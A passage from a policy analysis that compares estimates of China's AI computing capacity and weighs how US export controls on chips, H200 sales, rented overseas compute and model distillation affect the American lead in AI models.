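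Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards, which aren't meant for data centres, could explain another part of the gap. Chinese companies have bought more than 1 million of them this year to make up for the shortage, according to Tom's Hardware, and Epoch AI doesn't count most such cards as AI chips. Even if each were worth half an H100, they would add only about 500,000 H100e, which would take the updated count past IFP's figure but not up to ChinaTalk's. Such cards could matter much more later, because Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million of a newer workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500, at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027.

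Totals can also differ by whether they count H200s that customers have applied for, that the US has licensed, or that have arrived. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) found in August that deliveries to China were still highly uncertain. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk. Those chips would have increased IFP's total by a quarter. They would also have counted as Chinese by ownership, unlike the chips that ByteDance rents from Oracle.

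China's compute has grown quickly since the end of 2025, but its share of the world total has probably fallen. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6 times a year, the rate Epoch AI measured to mid-2026, it reached about 45 million H100e in early November.

| Estimate | China's total (million H100e) | Share of 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| April count, brought up to date | 4.3 | 10% |
| IFP, October 2026 | 4.6 | 10% |
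| ChinaTalk, November 2026 (implied) | 6 | 13% |

All three shares are below the 14% for the end of 2025, ChinaTalk's only slightly. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because ChinaTalk's November figures suggest that Chinese companies were renting only about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which would make their total 2.3 million and their share about 12%.

The growth of the world total is well supported. Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. That quarter's shipments are more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole year, and other companies' chips add to the world total.

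About 5.7 million of the 8.8 million H100e in IFP's forecast for 2027, or 65%, would be American-designed chips, and the other 3.1 million would be Chinese-designed. Rentals would make up about half of the American-designed part. The total would grow 1.9 times in a year, which is slower than the world's recent growth, so China's share would fall further even though the forecast assumed Chinese companies could keep renting.

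### All compute and frontier-usable compute

A national total includes chips that no company could use together to train a leading model, such as those in servers that smugglers sold to dozens of buyers or that a city installed for local firms. CSIS argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one of its AI developers to match American developers.

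ChinaTalk's November model estimates the frontier-usable part separately, counting installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including rented ones.

| | All compute (million H100e) | Frontier-usable (million H100e) | Frontier-usable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.2 | 1.2 | about 100% |
| Inside China | 4.8 | 2.4 | 50% |
| Total | 6.0 | 3.6 | 60% |

Only the 1.2 million H100e of rented compute is ChinaTalk's own figure. The others follow from its statements that rentals are a fifth of all compute and a third of the frontier-usable part. If the total inside China is nearer 3.1 million, as in the updated count, and half of it is frontier-usable, then China has about 2.8 million H100e of frontier-usable compute, including rentals. Rentals would then be 28% of all compute instead of a fifth, and 43% of the frontier-usable part instead of a third.

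The 2,000-chip threshold is low. CSIS puts the largest American training runs at about 100,000 GPUs, so a cluster one-fiftieth that size would still count as frontier-usable. The 3.6 million is best read as an upper limit on what China could put into very large training runs, and most of it is probably in sites far smaller than the biggest American ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Huawei's Horinger campus as one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity, but its 81,000 H100e are only about 2% of ChinaTalk's frontier-usable total. Colossus 2, at about 1.5 million H100e in late November, has more capacity than all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

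Comparisons of training compute also give the United States a larger lead than comparisons of all compute. IFP puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1, according to ServerNews. The end-of-2025 figures put the advantage in all compute at 5 to 1, with rented chips counted toward the user's country. China's many H20s and small clusters could explain part of the difference. The choice of unit could explain another part, since IFP counts Blackwell chips as 50% more compute than the H100e measure does, and most new American capacity is Blackwell chips. Both ratios are valid, but applying the training ratio to China's total of 4.6 million H100e would imply that the United States had 74 million, far more than the whole world had at the time.

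## How the estimates are used in arguments over export controls

The American case for strict controls has four premises: that the United States has far more compute than China, that compute largely determines what AI a country can build and run, that the controls cause much of the gap, and that loosening them would let China close it. Anthropic, which benefits if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, argues that stopping evasion of the controls and the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Opponents dispute all four premises, but their case against the first is much weaker than their case against the others.

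### The size of the American lead

Writers who favour controls cite very different ratios of American to Chinese AI compute. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that the United States makes about 50 times as much as China and has about 16 times as much. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a ratio of 10 for total compute, and AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* gives five. IFP expected the United States to have 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. The higher figure counts Blackwell chips at their 4-bit speed.

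Most of this spread comes from differing definitions. The largest ratios are for chips produced in a year, counted by the designer's country. The ratio of 16 is for the computing capacity that the leading AI developers can use, and the ratio of five is close to the 5.2 to 1 from counting all chips by user. ChinaTalk's range for China at the end of 2025 is wide, but the United States is still ahead by about eight to one at the low end, 1.8 million H100e, and three to one at the high end, 4.8 million. King's upper limit of 9 million rented H100e would put China ahead, but King doesn't think that figure is likely.

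Carelessness about definitions affects the debate. The law and policy site Just Security, citing the Federal Reserve, wrote that the United States "controls" 74% of high-end AI compute and China 14%. Those shares are based on where publicly known machines are located, not on who controls them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known sceptic about the US lead. He has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" and, in a remark that Blablová and Rahman quote, "right behind us". His claim is defensible about the design of single chips, since Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's speed on paper. It is wrong about quantity, because Huawei will probably produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia this year. Blablová and Rahman also point out that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips.

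### From compute to months of lead

A country's compute fairly directly limits how much AI it can run, because each chip can answer only so many requests. The effect of compute on the quality of a country's best models is harder to measure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an estimate by IFP. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, a 16-fold advantage should put American models about 13 months ahead. The observed lead is about six and a half months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers.

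IFP's conversion equates a 16-fold compute advantage with a 13-month lead, or 3.25 months per doubling. Erasing half that lead is therefore equivalent to quadrupling compute, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. At the same rate, a 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's range, would take a 170-fold compute advantage if nobody copied others' models.

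Other ways of converting a compute gap into a lag in years give very different answers. Some start from how fast developers learn to reach a given capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls 4-fold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the chips reaches the same capability two years later.

| Basis for the conversion | Lead implied by 16 times the compute |
|---|---|
| Compute needed falls 4-fold a year | 24 months |
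| Astral Codex Ten: 10 times the compute is worth 1–2 years | 14–29 months |
| IFP | 13 months |
| Compute needed falls 16-fold a year | 12 months |
| Compute needed falls 60-fold a year | 8 months |
| AI Futures Project: 5 times the compute is worth 3–6 months | 5–10 months |

The 4-fold rate is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites as one of several estimates that look alike but measure different things. The 16- and 60-fold rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which gets one or the other depending on how it averages the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten.

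At 60-fold a year, distillation has almost nothing left to explain, while at 4-fold a year it would have to explain about 17 months. The 60-fold rate isn't strong evidence against IFP, however, because MIRI's measure tracks how few resources later developers need to match earlier models, and some of those developers probably used distillation.

The ratio of 16 is also open to question. With the ratio of 5.2 for all compute, IFP's own conversion gives a lead of just under eight months, close to the observed lead. IFP has a good reason to prefer the higher ratio, since H20s and small clusters are of little use for training leading models. But the compute that matters most is what one developer can concentrate on one project, and nobody publishes that figure. The AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. A Chinese developer with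 a larger share of its country's smaller total could partly make up for China's deficit.

Estimates of the observed US lead also vary. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of the best Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In July 2026, after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba, La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) reported a gap of a few weeks. A ChinaTalk article suggests adding two months to the usual estimates, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months before releasing them.

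Distillation happens on a large scale. Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The same article describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The experiment shows that distillation works well for small models, but not how much a leading Chinese model gains from an American one. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* warns that a stronger model's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned and don't always help.

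IFP calibrated its estimate of six and a half months on experiments like DeepSeek's, so the figure doesn't rest on subtraction alone, but the evidence is thin. Followers also save compute in other ways. ChinaTalk lists published research, stolen secrets and cheaper training data that American companies paid a premium for months earlier, and so suspects that China gains more than six and a half months in all. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers are big enough to close the whole gap.

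Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%. If IFP is right and the defences last, the gap should widen over the coming year towards 13 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* already reports that it could reach nine months. Any change will be hard to attribute to the defences, because the United States restricted rented chips in the same weeks, and Artificial Analysis, which runs one of the main rankings, changed its method.

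### How much of the gap the controls explain

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes China's "large and growing deficit" in compute to controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The evidence that controls have had this effect is strongest for equipment and memory. ASML has never been able to sell China its most advanced machines, which is one reason Huawei gets so few working chips from its wafers. The ban on high-bandwidth memory also leaves Huawei with dies it can't make into finished chips.

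The effect of the controls on purchases is less clear. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought 10–20% of Nvidia's A100s before the first controls. Nvidia's chips provided about 13 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, and 10–20% of that is 1.3 to 2.6 million. ChinaTalk's median estimates for legal purchases, smuggling and rentals add up to 1.9 million, near the middle of that range. By this rough measure, Chinese companies could use about as large a share of Nvidia's chips after three years of controls as before them.

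The controls may still have had an effect. More than half of the 1.9 million was in other countries' data centres, where Washington can try to cut off access to it. Without the controls, Chinese companies might also have bought a larger share as AI grew. They spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025, according to public reports cited by the AI Futures Project, partly because they had less to buy and partly because of Beijing's own restrictions. China barred government-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips that year, according to Asia Financial's *ByteDance, Alibaba 'Looking to Place Big Orders' For Nvidia's H200*.

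Huang blames the controls for the fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to "zero". He wants to sell more chips to China so that its developers keep using American technology, which would also benefit Nvidia. A related objection is that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking by giving Huawei customers it would otherwise lose to Nvidia. Some evidence supports this. Scarcity has let Huawei raise its prices, and DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's tools to Huawei's. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes China's adaptations as "increasingly durable".

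IFP replies that China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, and that Chinese factories can't meet demand, so American chips would add to China's total instead of replacing Chinese chips. IFP was right about supply in 2026, when Huawei admitted that it couldn't fill its orders. But by 2030, the extra revenue and experience may have produced better factories. IFP's reply also weakens its own forecast, because if Beijing is determined to protect its chipmakers, it will restrict imports, and allowing American chip sales will add less compute than IFP fears.

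Chinese officials mostly object to the controls as unfair and don't dispute the estimates. In late July 2026, after a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model and acquiring banned Nvidia chips, Beijing denounced American "hegemony" over AI and threatened trade retaliation, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. ByteDance's founder banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let a company overtake its rivals. The same article quotes a former ByteDance researcher as saying that the chip shortage had led some developers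 to distil.

### The H200 decision

The January 2026 rule on the H200 is the clearest test of the fourth premise. The BIS (2026) press release said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Huang's argument. To get a case-by-case review, an exporter had to meet a long list of conditions, which Mondaq (2026) sets out:

- The chip's total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth had to be below the rule's limits.
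- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export.
- The total TPP sent to China and Macau had to stay below 50% of the TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- The sales could not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- The Chinese buyer had to check its own customers, and the exporter had to name any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

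The easier review applied only to exports from the United States. Re-exports and shipments from other countries still faced a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States for testing first. The US government announced a 25% tariff on such imports a day after the rule.

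The 50% condition would allow China up to a third of all the H200s in the two countries, but a much smaller share of their combined compute, since American companies also buy Blackwells.

Opponents of the sales argued that three million H200s would exceed what China could make for years. Estimates of Chinese production support this claim. Chinese designers together will probably supply at most 1.3 million H100e in 2026, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 if it has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Three million H200s would roughly equal all the Chinese-designed chips that IFP expected China to have at the end of 2027. Only very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory would make the claim false by 2030.

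If American companies use 73% of the world's 45 million H100e, they have about 33 million against China's 4.6 million, a lead of seven to one. Selling China three million H200s would cut that lead to a little over four to one. IFP forecasts that unrestricted sales could shrink the lead to as little as 1.2 to 1, but this forecast covers only compute produced in 2026, so China's total stock could still be far smaller.

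The number was plausible. Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to documents released by a House committee in November and reported in Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The outcome of those requests shows that a licence count is a poor measure of compute.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
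| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved in the same period | 879,000 |
| Delivered by May 2026 | None |
| Received on the mainland by ByteDance and Tencent, August 2026 | About 20,000 |
| Implied by Nvidia's H200 revenue from China, August to October 2026 | About 86,000 |

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* gives the delivery figure for May and reports that a Commerce official described shipments in July as very few. The last row is Nvidia's $2.4 billion of revenue, as reported in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, divided by $28,000, the price of an H100 in 2024. Sales in the previous quarter were under 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so the total since January is probably a little over 100,000 chips. Counting approvals as deliveries would overestimate that total about eightfold.

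Both Washington and Beijing limited H200 sales to China. Beijing told its companies to hold off buying the chips, according to 80,000 Hours, and first allowed sales around the middle of the year. Washington cut some requests heavily, approving 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba asked for, but it approved the requests from Tencent, Baidu and BYD in full. Nvidia has since halted all H200 shipments to China, including those the United States had approved.

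### The rule on rented chips

The November 2026 rule covers chips that never enter China. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, but only 200 B300s, because TPP counts their fast 4-bit mode. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between sites. Jones Day adds that the rule also applies when somebody else uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

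A threshold this low would have caught one well-known case. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, according to 80,000 Hours. They had rented about 300 Nvidia servers, or about 2,400 chips at eight per server, which is three times the threshold if the chips were H100s.

The rule has several gaps:

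- **Data centres in the United States.** The licence requirement covers data centres "anywhere in the world" in some law firms' summaries, but ChinaTalk reports that American ones are exempt for now. A Chinese company could therefore apparently rent chips in Virginia without a licence, however many it used. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.
- **Recommendation systems.** A data centre needs no licence for compute used only to rank, filter or suggest content. ByteDance, probably the largest tenant in Johor, runs some of the biggest such systems in the world, and from outside a chip recommending videos looks the same as one training a model.
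- **Intermediaries.** The rule covers indirect access, but a regulator has to find out who is behind the company that signs the lease. Megaspeed shows how hard that can be.
- **Licensing.** BIS will review applications case by case and has published no criteria. It expects only about a hundred more applications a year.

It is unclear whether US export rules cover renting computing capacity to Chinese companies. BIS used to advise that they did not, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such rentals, which suggests BIS thought it needed new legislation. BIS now says these rentals have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment described them as perfectly legal.

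In ChinaTalk's model of the rule's effects, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops puts China's frontier-usable compute a bit more than a month further behind where it would otherwise have been by the end of 2028. Uncertainty about how much rented compute the rule will stop accounts for about half the spread in the model's results, so enforcement matters more than the size of the rented pool. If the relationship is steady, stopping half of all rentals would set China back five or six months, and stopping all of them would set it back ten or more.

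A simple check gives a similar answer. ChinaTalk estimates that rentals are a third of China's frontier-usable compute, and IFP expected the compute available to China to grow 1.9-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. At that rate, China would need nearly eight months to replace the rentals. If rentals are 43%, as the lower estimate of chips inside China implies, it would need more than ten months.

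BIS returned, without a decision, the applications for 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for their own data centres in Southeast Asia. Those chips would have nearly doubled the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk's model leaves out the rule's other half, which may matter as much. BIS ended a procedure that let chip factories and packaging companies self-certify that they could supply Chinese designers without a licence. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Forecasters expected Chinese designers to supply up to 3.5 million AI chips this year, and factories outside China make about 1 million of those. Nobody knows how many of them BIS will license.

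### National shares written into law

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, did more than any rule since to control where the world's compute could be located. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any country, but exempted eighteen allies and let most other countries receive chips up to a national cap. Licence applications for China and other countries under arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial.

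The rule also limited where individual companies could put their chips. A cloud company could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. In exchange, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with a million chips could have put at most 70,000 in Malaysia, and would have needed at least four countries to place the full 25% outside the allied group.

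These were shares by location, applied one company at a time. That made them easy to check, because a company knows where its own chips are, and no one had to estimate the world total. But they would not have fixed any country's share of access to computing capacity. A chip in Johor would have counted towards the company's 7% limit for Malaysia whether the tenant was a Malaysian bank or ByteDance. The Carnegie Endowment says the rule took only limited steps towards restricting cloud access.

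The caps exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per buyer each year. Smugglers could have used many small companies to stay under that limit, much as they use shell companies now.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, days before companies had to comply, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The November 2026 rule formally repealed it and replaced the worldwide system with licences for a few destinations. These include the United Arab Emirates and the five countries that BIS considers a high risk for diversion, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The 50% limit on H200 sales is a later, narrower version of the idea. It ties China's supply of one product to America's but does not address total compute.

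### Conclusions that depend on the estimate

By IFP's conversion, a delay in compute causes a much shorter delay in model quality, though both sides often treat the two as equal. China's compute nearly doubles in a year, while more chips and better methods together are worth about a 13-fold increase in compute over the same period. Losing a third of its frontier-usable compute therefore sets China back almost eight months in compute but only about two months in the quality of its best models.

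The table applies the same conversion to the two decisions. It starts from IFP's estimate that 4.6 million H100e will be available to China at the end of 2026, and it counts each approved chip as one H100e.

| Change | China's compute (million H100e) | Effect on the American lead in models |
|---|---|---|
| China receives all 879,000 approved chips | 5.5 | 0.8 months shorter |
| ByteDance and Alibaba get 1.12 million H200s | 5.7 | 1.0 month shorter |
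| China receives 3 million H200s | 7.6 | 2.4 months shorter |
| All rentals stop | 3.6 | 1.1 months longer |

Depending on which of the other conversions above is used, three million H200s would be worth about one to five months. That is less than either side implies, but it isn't trivial against a total lead of about seven months. The table also leaves out the chips' value for serving customers, which rises in proportion to the number of chips.

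Several conclusions hold under every serious estimate. American companies can use several times as much compute as Chinese ones. Chinese factories can't replace American chips at scale before 2028, and selling China millions of H200s would add more computing capacity than those factories can. Forecasts of Huawei's output by McGuire, IFP and Epoch AI differ by a factor of two or more, but even the highest puts it at a few per cent of Nvidia's.

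Other conclusions change with the estimate. It isn't possible to say whether China would lose more computing capacity if rentals ended or if smuggling ended, because the plausible ranges overlap, at 0.6–1.8 million H100e for rentals and 0.2–1.3 million for smuggling. Whether the controls are steadily shrinking China's share also depends on the estimate. The share falls from 14% to 10% between the end of 2025 and November 2026 if the April count is right, but hardly changes if ChinaTalk's later model is right. The number of months the controls have added to the American lead is the least certain figure, because estimating it requires guessing what China would have bought without them and converting compute into capability.

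Better estimates would not end the dispute, because people draw opposite conclusions from the same US lead. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", while pushing to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales. ChinaTalk's article on distillation argues that the compute lead would let the United States slow its AI development for safety without losing first place. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and none had a clear answer.

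### Customer checks and chip reporting

The new rules could improve the data as a side effect. Rentals and smuggling are the two largest sources of uncertainty about China's total. Assuming the errors are independent, knowing both exactly would reduce the width of ChinaTalk's range for the end of 2025 from about 1.8 million H100e to about 0.6 million.

Customer checks address the first of these. Under the November rule, a chip supplier has to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are Chinese-owned, directly or through other companies, and keep records of the answers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before going ahead. BIS would then learn from licence applications who rents the largest clusters, which ChinaTalk couldn't find out when it asked the big American cloud companies. BIS could publish the total compute it has licensed for Chinese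 tenants without naming any of them, but it has announced no plan to do so. It is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

Reporting requirements would help track chips after they are exported. American companies can ship chips to the five high-risk countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments every month. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports, and comparing the two sets of reports would show how many chips arrived and where they went. Inspectors could then look for any missing chips, as Nvidia did informally at Megaspeed. The January rule on H200s also requires exporters to state how many units they have shipped in the United States, a number that Nvidia doesn't normally publish by model.

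Much of this information stays inside the government. The House committee could release the H200 figures only because the Export Control Reform Act lets it disclose licensing data when it finds that secrecy is against the national interest. If the government regularly published totals by country, with a delay of a few months, outside analysts could check their models against them, as Epoch AI did with Huang's remark about 4 million Hopper chips.

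The checks also give landlords a new reason to lie about their tenants. Until November, Chinese companies renting in Johor broke no clear rule, and press reports and tender documents often named them. Now a landlord that admits to having a Chinese tenant may lose access to American chips. Such data shouldn't be read too literally. For example, after Malaysia began requiring export permits in response to American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Smugglers may have stopped or may have moved to a route that nobody was measuring.
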